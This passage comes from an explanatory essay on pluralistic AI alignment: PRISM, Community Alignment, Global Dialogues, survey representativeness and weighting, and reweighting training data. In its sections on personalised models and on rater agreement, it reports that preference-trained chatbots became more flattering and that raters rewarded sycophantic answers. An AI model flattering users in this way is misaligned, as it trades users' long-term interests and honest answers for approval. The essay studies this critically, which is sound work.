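People from different backgrounds started somewhat different conversations. Older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did, and people from the United States asked about abortion more than people from any other region. A model could therefore do well in a region because it is good at the topics people there bring up. To limit this problem, Kirk and colleagues compared the models using 1,246 people who had equal numbers of the three kinds of conversation.

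Rankings still changed with the topic and the region. The model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, while claude-2 showed the opposite pattern. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 fell four places among participants in the United States, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa.

But small samples also change the ranks. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random and found that the scores were spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, with no clear winner. In a sample that size, each pair of models is compared only about 14 times. If two models were equally good, the result would be 9 to 5 or more uneven about 42 per cent of the time. With 10 people, each pair is compared about once, and almost any model can rank highly.

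Only 60 participants were born in Asia, so chance could account for much of llama-7b's fall there. The African sample had 118 people, but 91 of them were South African. The American result is more reliable because it comes from over 300 people.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) gives better evidence that ranks depend on who is asked. The researchers, who work at Prolific, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. The researchers recruited similar numbers for each group, so chance is unlikely to explain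 why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. They still put the probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall at 95.6 per cent, and the mix of ages mattered more for the places below it.

### Letting one group choose for everyone

A change in rank doesn't show how much anyone gains or loses. Kirk and colleagues measured those gains and losses in an experiment on the British and American samples, in which some people choose a model and everyone has to use it. The American version went as follows.

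1. The computer draws a group of people to make the choice. In four versions it draws 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample. In three others it draws 100 people who are all men, all white, or all 45 or older.
2. The group picks the model with the highest average rating among its members.
3. Everyone in the population gets that model. Their welfare is the average rating they gave it in their own conversations. The researchers calculate this for the whole population and separately for people who aren't men, people who aren't white, and people under 45.
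4. The computer repeats the draw many times, which gives a range of possible welfare levels for each way of choosing the group.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second measure of welfare, which was how often people rated a model highest when it was one of the four on offer. One way of choosing the group counts as better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare.

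Smaller samples of respondents were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. Samples of 100 men picked models that served the American population worse than those picked by samples of 100 drawn from everyone. When all the respondents came from one group, people outside it tended to be worse off.

All-white groups appeared to do better than representative groups for the population as a whole, but people who weren't white were worse off.

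An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a population is 70 per cent white, and its members rate two models as follows.

| | White people (70%) | Other people (30%) | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70 | 50 | 64.0 |
| Model Y | 66 | 58 | 63.6 |

A representative group of 100 can barely detect a difference of 0.4 points, so it picks Y almost half the time. An all-white group sees a difference of 4 points and picks X more often. The all-white group therefore produces a slightly higher average, but everyone else is 8 points worse off whenever it picks X over Y. Someone who checked only the average would conclude that leaving out the minority had improved the result. Maximin would favour Y, because the worst-off group rates Y at 58 and X at 50.

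The experiment was limited because each group could only choose among 21 existing models, instead of getting one trained on its own feedback. The samples were small, and the average participant had rated only 14 of the models. Groups may also have picked different models because they talked about different things. But the results were similar in Britain, with the second measure of welfare, and when the researchers filled in the missing ratings with estimates.

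### No model was most people's favourite

When people in the American sample saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they had chosen at random. They would choose it less often if they saw all 20 of its rivals at once, so Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone.

The winner may still have served the other 55 per cent well, since someone who rated it 88 and another model 90 counts as preferring a different model. The finding is stronger evidence that people have different favourites than that a shared model would serve them badly.

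### Personalised models

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on everyone's pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. A model personalised to each user could satisfy people with minority tastes without making the majority's answers worse.

In the three-group example, giving everyone their own first choice would raise average utility from 2.10, for the best shared option, to 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.50. It would also remove the need to decide how much each group counts.

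PRISM-X tested how much of this gain is available in practice. The 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was a version of that model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The third was trained on the same data but also received a short code for each person, added to that person's messages. The fourth was a Llama model given a written description of the user.

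| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating compared with generic model | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Written description | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Personalised training raised ratings the most, but pooled training achieved three-quarters of the same gain. The difference was about 1.5 points out of 100, and it was not statistically significant when people ranked the models after full conversations. Kirk and colleagues had expected that training a model on people's contradictory preferences might make it worse for each of them, but they found no sign of this.

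The gap may be small because people mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or because the pooled model inferred hidden context from the messages, for example by learning which style people who ask about religion tend to like. Both trained models also had the advantage of being tested on people whose preferences they were trained on. The small gap therefore doesn't show that pooling works for people the dataset missed, such as the millions of potential users who don't speak English.

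The poor result for written descriptions may not apply to leading commercial chatbots, because the researchers used small models and simple prompts. The models given descriptions also lost partly because their answers were shorter. Length accounts for part of the two trained models' advantage too, but the personally trained model still had a significant lead over the generic one after an adjustment for length.

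The answers people prefer in a short conversation may also be bad for them. Both kinds of training made answers more flattering and more like a friend's, and participants rated such answers higher. They couldn't have known how months of these conversations would affect them. A personalised model fitted to these ratings could therefore give each user more of something they would reject if they knew its effects.

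The same study casts doubt on using a language model in place of respondents as a cheap way to enlarge samples. GPT-4o read participants' profiles and the transcripts of their conversations, then ranked the four models on their behalf. It came close to the overall ranking but identified a participant's favourite only 40 per cent of the time.

### Shared defaults and limits

Even with personalisation, some decisions still apply to everyone. Gârbacea would let users choose tone, length and technical detail, for example, but wants the same standards for all users on factual accuracy, safety and harm to other people. She would allow personalisation on value-laden topics only with safeguards.

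Someone has to set these limits, and people disagree about what counts as harmful or misleading. Gârbacea proposes open deliberation and procedures for challenging the limits. That is reasonable, but it raises again the questions of who takes part and how much each person counts. Personalisation removes those questions mainly for matters of style, where a bad compromise does the least damage.

A personalised model also needs a default for new users. In PRISM-X, the researchers trained a generic code on everyone's preferences, for the model to use with people it had no data about. A new user's first conversations would therefore depend on whose preferences the developers had pooled.

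PRISM participants disagreed about how important it is for a chatbot to reflect their values or culture. Their average rating was 54 out of 100, with ratings spread widely on both sides. The average for giving factual and informative answers was 89.

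## Community Alignment, a test of how the options on offer change the result

PRISM participants could choose only among answers that 21 models had written. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limits what such a dataset can record, however carefully the researchers choose the participants. In the paper's example, a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model almost always writes the secular reply, raters never compare the two, and a reward model can't learn that some of them wanted the religious one.

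Group weights can't correct for a missing option. In the three-group example, C has the highest average utility because Group 3 values it at 10. If people see only A and B, Group 3 picks B, and the data don't show that its members would have preferred C. Even if the developers gave Group 3 all of the weight, the result would be B.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how often everyday chatbot answers leave options out. They then collected Community Alignment, a dataset with a deliberately more varied choice of answers.

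### The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions

They measured variety using the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which the Moral Machine researchers had compared with their clusters of countries. The first axis runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and are more open to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which give more weight to autonomy, tolerance and having a say in decisions.

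Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived these axes from the World Values Survey. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the survey questions for each axis. Those for the first include how important God is in the respondent's life and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Those for the second include whether the respondent trusts other people and would sign a petition. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains that the map comes from factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many answers, applied to national-level figures. The map therefore describes how countries differ, and two people in the same country may differ in other ways.

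### The survey of 15,000 people

Zhang and colleagues first ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants could also write the replies they would have liked. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions best separated their preferences. The polling company YouGov then recruited 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race.

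The survey had 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother or for a wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. Each person saw 20 prompts, chosen at random, and for each picked one of four answers written by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. One was the model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position between them. Seventy per cent of the prompts used an Inglehart-Welzel dimension, and the rest used individualism or gender roles.

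On the first axis, a secular-rational choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A person's position was the average of these scores, so someone who chose two secular-rational answers, one balanced and one traditional scored (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. The second axis worked the same way, with 1 for self-expression and 0 for survival. Choices of the default answer did not count.

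In all five countries, people's scores varied widely around the balanced midpoint, but the countries differed little from one another. Zhang and colleagues think the countries may have been similar because the prompts were about everyday matters rather than subjects like abortion. If so, changing the countries' weights would have little effect on everyday questions, because the disagreement is within countries.

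### The answers of 21 models

The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, all available by early 2025, and collected 20 answers per prompt from each model. They used GPT-4o to classify which way each answer leaned relative to the balanced answer from the survey. Its classifications matched the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

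In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41 per cent of people's preference scores were at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less consistently. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked in English for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement, while its Hindi introduction stressed free access, accuracy and saving time.

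The 41 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out the cases where people picked the default answer. Americans picked it 61 per cent of the time, and even people in India, who picked it least, did so 35 per cent of the time. The researchers excluded these choices because the default usually duplicated one end of the scale, but this also removed many of the cases in which people liked what a model already writes. With the default included, scores shift towards self-expression, although many people in every country still lean towards survival values.

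Each person's score also rests on very few answers. About 14 of the 20 prompts would concern the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, or 7 each if evenly split. Excluding the default choices leaves the average American with about three scored answers per dimension. Suppose all Americans had identical tastes and were equally likely to pick each of the three non-default answers to a prompt. By chance, 37 per cent would score on the traditional side, 37 per cent on the secular-rational side and 26 per cent exactly at the midpoint. That would put 63 per cent at or above the midpoint, and the same goes for the second dimension. If the lowest model scores were at the midpoint of both dimensions, 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40 per cent, of these identical people would count as matching the models.

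A model's score averages many more answers than a person's, so it varies much less by chance. The survey shows that people sometimes choose answers that models rarely write. It is less clear how much of the spread in people's scores reflects lasting differences between them.

### Why more samples and more models don't help

Developers usually run a model several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, to get answers to compare. Each answer is generated independently, so a model that favours one kind of answer tends to repeat it. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four answers began with "Of course!"

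Averaged across the models tested, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional answer, and 30 per cent contained a survival one. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4 per cent. The developers would need 23 answers to have a 60 per cent chance of including a traditional one, and more if the chance varied between prompts. Few raters would read that many. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, didn't reliably help, because different words can express the same values.

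Taking each answer from a different model fails to produce varied options when the models share a default answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar answers across more than 70 models. They scored pairs of answers by similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. When one model answered the same open-ended question 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

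*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes how much this proves. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still had a similarity above 0.8 because they addressed the same question. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question does not explain all of their similarity. But nobody had measured how varied people's own answers would be. Most models asked for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for it. The Community Alignment survey includes a human comparison, but it records which answers people choose, not what they would write.

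### Asking for four different answers at once

Zhang and colleagues solve this by having one model write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once one kind of answer is in the set, another of the same kind becomes less likely. The instruction doesn't name any values. For the message about procrastinating, GPT-4o's answers now included a sympathetic chat, a push to spend five minutes on the task, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity.

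One sentence of instructions raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent. This is a large improvement, but many sets still lacked one or both kinds of answer.

Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, also found that asking for the answers together produced more varied answers than independent sampling, at comparable quality. Merely asking for originality may help less. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried five more inventive wordings of a request for a metaphor, the answers became less similar, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

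### Training on the wider choice

The researchers tested whether the extra variety helps a model learn by pairing opening messages from PRISM with three sets of answers: independent ones from a single Llama model, the original ones from 21 models, and four deliberately different ones from the same Llama model. GPT-4o played a user with a particular value and picked the answer that expressed it most. They then trained models on these choices and had GPT-4o judge whether each trained model expressed the value more than the original model did. A win rate of 50 per cent means training changed nothing.

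The table shows results for the larger of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

| Value to learn | One model, independent answers | 21 models, original PRISM answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
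| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |

Even the values that models already favour became easier to learn, because learning a preference requires contrasting answers. The researchers also tried training on the preferred answers alone, and reinforcement learning with GPT-4o's verdict as the reward. Across the three training methods and both model sizes, win rates ranged from 50 to 65 per cent with the original PRISM answers and from 55 to 96 per cent with the deliberately different ones.

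A fourth method left the model unchanged and put ten examples of preferred answers in its instructions. With this method, the smaller model's win rate for survival values was 43 per cent using the deliberately different answers and 49 per cent using PRISM's. This was the only result in which PRISM's answers did better.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is fair because the question is whether a model can learn a given judge's preferences from the answers available, even if that judge makes mistakes. The argument holds for the comparison between datasets, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the models trained for them.

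### The released dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 choices by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66 per cent of the choices are in languages other than English. Conversations ran for two to four turns, and at each turn annotators picked their favourite of four answers from Llama-3.3-70B. In the first turn, three of the answers were deliberately different and the fourth was the default. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. Annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on the same answers.

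Some conversations began with prompts the researchers had prepared, and others with the annotator's own. The researchers left politics and mental or emotional health out of the prepared prompts, so a message like the grieving user's would appear mainly when annotators raised the subject themselves.

The recruiters tried to match each country's users of generative AI rather than its whole population, but had trouble doing so. In India, 69 per cent of annotators were men and 74 per cent were under 35. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. Each group's share is within 5 percentage points of its target, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, whose share is within 10.

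Balancing the sample within each country does not determine how to weight the countries against each other. India has about two-thirds of the five countries' combined population but supplies 33 per cent of all annotators, while France supplies 14 per cent.

The subset isn't balanced by education or politics either. Among its American members, 41 per cent had done graduate study and 9 per cent had no education beyond secondary school. About 34 per cent described themselves as left-leaning and 15 per cent as right-leaning. All annotators also needed some English to read the instructions. So the dataset offers more traditional answers than its predecessors did, but may still include too few people who would choose them.

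### Who writes the alternatives

Annotators choose between answers written by a model, so the model determines how a traditional answer sounds. If it writes a stilted religious answer and a graceful secular one, a religious person may pick the secular answer for its style. The data will then record the wrong preference, and reweighting won't reveal the mistake.

The training experiment showed signs of this risk. One model, trained on the deliberately different answers to express secular-rational values, called itself a "critical thinker" when asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food. A judge looking for secular-rational values could reward that label even if the answer was no better. For the released dataset, the researchers told the model not to open with phrases like "From Y perspective", which makes the stereotypes less obvious but doesn't necessarily remove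 them.

The definitions can also caricature a value. GPT-4o's instructions followed the World Values Survey in linking survival values to ethnocentrism and low levels of trust and tolerance. But someone who wants practical advice about saving money isn't necessarily hostile to foreigners, and a model trained to please that person could learn hostility to foreigners along with practicality.

Asking more people to write their own answers, as the exploratory study did, would help find what the model misses. It would also reduce an information asymmetry, since the annotators can't know which answers they weren't shown. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) places Meta's 15,000-person project at the consultative end of public participation, where people give their views but the organisation keeps control of the process. The five countries are a further limit, since none is in Africa or East Asia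 and two value dimensions are unlikely to cover everything people there would want from a chatbot.

### Later tests of the data

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on PRISM and on the balanced English part of Community Alignment. With PRISM, the reward models relied heavily on recognising which of the 21 models had written an answer. That shortcut isn't available in Community Alignment, where the same model writes all four answers. But the reward models were much worse at predicting unseen choices by annotators with no more than a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators joined in the second round of recruitment, so the cause could be their education or something else about that round.

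Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used the dataset to study whether raters reward chatbots for agreeing with them (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). Three of the researchers had also worked on Community Alignment. The team measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 10.6 in an Anthropic dataset. When users made invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

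This could mean that asking people about their values makes them less susceptible to flattery. The options may also partly explain the difference, because the two answers were equally agreeable in 70 per cent of Community Alignment's pairs and 52 per cent of Chatbot Arena's. Among the remaining pairs, the more agreeable answer won 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment and 59 per cent in Chatbot Arena, so ties don't account for the whole difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that a measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what kind of judgement they are told to make.

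*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about all such data, arguing that raters' choices often don't express any real preference. Someone who has never thought about how a chatbot should discuss procrastination may pick one of four answers almost arbitrarily. Researchers can see that people disagree by having ten of them judge the same prompt, but they would have to ask the same person again to learn whether the preference lasts.

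## Global Dialogues and the weighting of worldwide surveys

Community Alignment covers five countries, and its researchers did not settle how much each one should count. Any survey that reports what the world thinks has to make this choice, deliberately or not. In September 2026, Gallup released a poll about AI covering 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reported that optimism outweighed concern. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. That figure counts every country equally, whatever its size, so if most of the people lived in the other three countries, most people could still feel negative about AI.

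The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that wants the public to have more say over AI, runs a repeated survey called Global Dialogues. Each wave asks roughly 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries how they use AI, whether they trust it and what they want from it. The eighth wave, described in the project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economic future they want. The project recruits people through Prolific, as PRISM did, and works with Remesh, a company whose software collects people's reasons as well as their answers. According to the project's *Global Dialogues* page, the aim is to steer model development and AI policy.

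The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the respondents "a representative sample of the globe". Evan Hadfield, who works there, and Andrew Konya have since published a way to check such claims, and it shows that their own survey, Global Dialogues, is not especially representative.

### The representativeness index

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, divide the world's population into cells, such as women aged 26 to 35 in Kenya. They then compare each cell's share of the sample, pᵢ, with its share of the population, qᵢ:

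index = 1 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

A score of 1 is a perfect match. If the three groups from the first section supply 80, 15 and 5 per cent of a sample but make up 55, 30 and 15 per cent of the population, the differences are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Half their sum is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. To match the population, the researchers would have to replace a quarter of the sample with people from other groups.

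The scores for Global Dialogues, averaged over seven waves, fall quickly as the cells get smaller.

| Cells defined by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gender | 0.99 |
| Continent | 0.83 |
| Country | 0.60 |
| Country and religion | 0.50 |
| Country and urban or rural home | 0.42 |
| Country, gender and age | 0.34 |

So a survey can have the right number of women and roughly the right number of Africans but draw both from the wrong places. The last score falls in the range that Hadfield and Konya's scale labels "poor" (below 0.4), but 1,000 people can't fill all 2,699 cells for country, gender and age. In simulations, even the best possible choice of 1,000 people scored only 0.79, and the Global Dialogues score is 43 per cent of that.

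Larger surveys don't necessarily score higher. The World Values Survey interviews about 57,600 people per wave but averages 0.20 on the same measure, because it covers only about 40 countries. Interviewing more people in those countries would do little to represent people elsewhere. Afrobarometer scores 0.53 and Latinobarómetro 0.48, but Hadfield and Konya compare each of these only with the population of the countries it covers, so the scores aren't comparable with the global ones.

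### What weighting costs

The usual remedy for a lopsided sample is post-stratification, which gives each respondent a weight of qᵢ/pᵢ. In the three-group sample, the weights are 0.55/0.80 = 0.69 for Group 1, 0.30/0.15 = 2 for Group 2 and 0.15/0.05 = 3 for Group 3. A beats B by 80 to 20 before weighting and by the correct 55 to 45 afterward.

The price is precision. In a sample of 1,000, the 50 members of Group 3 stand in for 150 people, so if chance delivers five unusual ones, they affect the result as much as fifteen would. The design effect measures how much weighting inflates the variance of an estimate:

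design effect = Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ = 0.55²/0.80 + 0.30²/0.15 + 0.15²/0.05 = 1.43.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Here 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 700 from a simple random sample. For a question that splits people evenly, the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.7 percentage points. (This assumes that people disagree within each group about as much as they do overall. In the invented population everyone in a group agrees, so one member of each would be enough.)

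Analysts who ignore this step will be overconfident. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) reports a simulation based on a survey of New York families in which the true standard error for one question was 2.2 percentage points, but treating the answers as a simple random sample gave 1.2.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee a low design effect. Suppose the three groups supply 65, 34 and 1 per cent of the sample. The index rises to 0.86 because fewer people are in the wrong group. But each member of Group 3 now needs a weight of 15, the design effect is 2.98, and 1,000 answers are equivalent to only 336. Oversampling a group wastes some interviews, while undersampling one makes the result depend on a handful of respondents. Hadfield and Konya therefore recommend reporting both the index and the design effect.

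Weighting Global Dialogues by country, gender and age gives an average design effect of 3.04 and an effective sample size of 189, which means a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Weighting by country and urban or rural home gives a design effect of 11.4 and an effective sample size of 96, because an online survey reaches so few rural people. The World Values Survey has an effective sample size of about 5,700, even though it scores lower on the index.

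The design effect alone would reduce 1,075 to about 350 (1,075 divided by 3.04). The figure of 189 is lower because the calculation also leaves out respondents who don't fall into any cell in the population tables. The published numbers imply that nearly half of respondents were left out this way. The index also counts them as misplaced, so if they went unmatched because of inconsistent age brackets or country names, the score of 0.34 makes the sample look worse than it was.

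### Empty cells and unusual volunteers

Weighting cannot correct for a group with no respondents. If the sample contains nobody from Group 3, researchers can only rescale the weights of the other two groups, to 65 and 35 per cent, and they could not detect the resulting errors from the data. A still wins the majority vote, but by an inflated margin. The ranking by average utility is badly wrong, because C, which has the highest average in the full population, comes last with 0.71, and B comes first with 1.71.

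Coarser cells avoid the gaps but hide differences. Gelman describes a common compromise, which is to match the totals for each characteristic separately, such as age and education, without matching every combination. He favours a regression that estimates thinly sampled cells partly from similar ones. The regression gives steadier results, but its estimate for an empty cell is a guess based on other people's answers.

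Weighting also assumes that the respondents in each cell are a random sample of the people in it. That is doubtful for people who have joined Prolific, as it was for the Moral Machine's players. If a respondent gets a weight of 15, her opinion counts fifteen times, however unusual it is.

### Equal people or equal countries

The formulas work with any target shares, so someone has to decide whom the total should represent. Hadfield and Konya's index weights everyone in the world equally. They call this a defensible default but accept that other targets can suit other purposes. For example, a survey about adapting to climate change could weight countries by their vulnerability.

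They also offer a version that sets each group's target in proportion to the square root of its population. When the three groups are countries, B wins instead of A under square-root weights, as it does under equal weights in the section on the Moral Machine.

| Target | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | A against B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 55% | 30% | 15% | 55 to 45 | A |
| Square root of population | 44% | 33% | 23% | 44 to 56 | B |
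| Equal per country | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 to 67 | B |

Population weights follow from the idea that where people live shouldn't affect how much they count. That idea is close to the anonymity condition required for equal weights in Harsanyi's theorem. But under population weights, a small country with unusual needs will almost never affect the total.

Equal weights per country protect against that. They suit a rule that every country has to accept, and they make sense to anyone who thinks a culture deserves to be heard however few people share it. But they make one person in a country of a million count as much as 1,000 people in a country of a billion. Weighting each country by the square root of its population reduces that ratio to about 32.

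Equal weights also depend on where the borders are. If Group 1 split into three countries whose people kept the same opinions, it would have three votes out of five and A would win again. With square-root weights, splitting Group 1 in two is enough, because its combined share rises to 53 per cent. Under population weights, its share wouldn't change. The problem is worse with equal weights per culture, because there is no official list of cultures and whoever draws up the list sets the weights.

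Hadfield and Konya argue for square roots on statistical grounds: the formula moves some interviews from large groups to small ones, which makes the estimates for small groups less noisy. That is a good reason to interview more people in small countries, but not to give them more weight in the world total, because researchers can weight the answers by population afterwards.

A separate argument for square-root weights comes from voting power. Suppose each country casts all its votes for whatever its majority prefers, and people vote as if tossing a coin. One person's chance of tipping her country's result is then inversely proportional to the square root of its population, so square-root weights give everyone roughly the same influence. This argument fits an assembly of national delegates better than a preference model, because a survey that adds up individual answers has no national voting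 blocs.

Many surveys collect about the same number of interviews in each country. UNDP's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* lists 1,026 interviews in Tunisia and 1,005 in the United States, which has nearly 30 times as many people. Similar sample sizes are sensible for comparing countries, but pooling the interviews without further weighting gives each country about equal weight, regardless of population. Population weights are the natural choice for a claim about what most people in the world think, and researchers who use other weights should say so next to the headline.

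### Education and class

Country weights can't correct for who answers within each country. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between invented proposals for regulating AI, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. They chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it put safety first.

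The online panels included few people with little education, so the polling company gave large weights to those it did find. When weights average 1, the design effect is 1 plus their variance, so readers can calculate effective sample sizes from the published figures.

| Country | Respondents | Share with low education | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2,060 | 5.2% | 17.4 | about 310 |
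| South Africa | 2,026 | 3.8% | 16.4 | about 310 |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 3.0% | 16.4 | about 440 |
| United States | 2,012 | 7.3% | 1.9 | about 1,910 |

India's low-education group has only about 107 people, and the spread of the weights is consistent with this group carrying more than half of the country's total weight. These people may well differ from other Indians with little schooling, since they belong to an online survey panel. More than half of all Indian respondents also failed a question that checked whether they were reading the instructions.

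Without the weights, the preferences stayed about the same size or grew slightly, and the preference for safety in India and China, which had fallen just short of statistical significance, became significant. This is reassuring about the main finding, but the weighted and unweighted results both rely on the same few less-educated volunteers.

Class did make some difference. Respondents with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less and government control more than others did. Support for regulating AI at all also rose with education and income, so an unweighted online sample would tend to overstate it.

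The pooled results give the seven countries nearly equal weight. India and China have about four-fifths of the seven countries' people but only 29 per cent of the respondents, and their respondents had the weakest preferences for safety. Population weights would therefore shrink the 12-point gap, though probably not reverse it, because the estimates lean towards safety in every country. Population weights could more easily reverse the overall preference for international rules, which Indian respondents shared, because Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

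Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tried to separate the influence of country from that of social position. They put questions about values from the European Social Survey to ten language models and scored how closely each model's answers matched those of each of the 50,116 respondents, who came from 29 European countries and Israel. The models agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. The gap in agreement between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, wider than the gap between any two social groups, such as Protestants and Muslims (0.05) or people living comfortably on their income and those finding it very difficult (0.04).

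Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in these scores. Fifteen social characteristics together explained about as much or somewhat less. Country and these characteristics together explained 28 to 43 per cent. When the researchers reweighted the countries to have the same social make-up, the differences between countries hardly changed. But on a narrower set of questions about personal values, country mattered much less for most models.

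This is indirect evidence about preferences, because two people can disagree equally with a model while wanting opposite things. Still, it suggests that balancing a sample by country leaves out much of what divides people, and balancing by class would not remove the differences between countries. Wightman and colleagues decided against population weights so that large countries would not dominate their results. That is reasonable in a study of differences between countries, but their overall averages therefore don't describe the average European.

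### Copying answers in training data

Developers can apply survey weights to the data that trains a model. Eckman, Ma and colleagues do this in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) by copying the answers of under-represented people. In the three-group sample, the weights of 0.69, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 1 to 2.9 to 4.4, or roughly 1 to 3 to 4. Keeping one copy of each Group 1 answer, three of each Group 2 answer and four of each Group 3 answer gives the groups shares of 55, 31 and 14 per cent, close to their shares of the population.

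One test of the method used models that detect offensive tweets. The invented population had equal numbers of two types of people, one more easily offended than the other, but the training data had twice as many labels from the more tolerant type. A model trained on this data underestimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the difference between the two types increased. Copying labels from the underrepresented type made the predicted shares about as accurate as training on a representative sample did.

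Accuracy in classifying tweets as offensive or not barely changed. Moving a prediction from 70 to 80 per cent doesn't change the classification, so a developer who checks only classifications could miss the bias. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying helped only on tweets that people disagreed about.

The test favoured the method because the researchers knew each person's type and the types accounted for all of the bias. With real people, weighting by age or education helps only if those characteristics are related to the answers. Copying also adds no new opinions, so a model trained on four copies of one Group 3 member's answer may learn that person's quirks.

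### Why equal weights predicted opinion better

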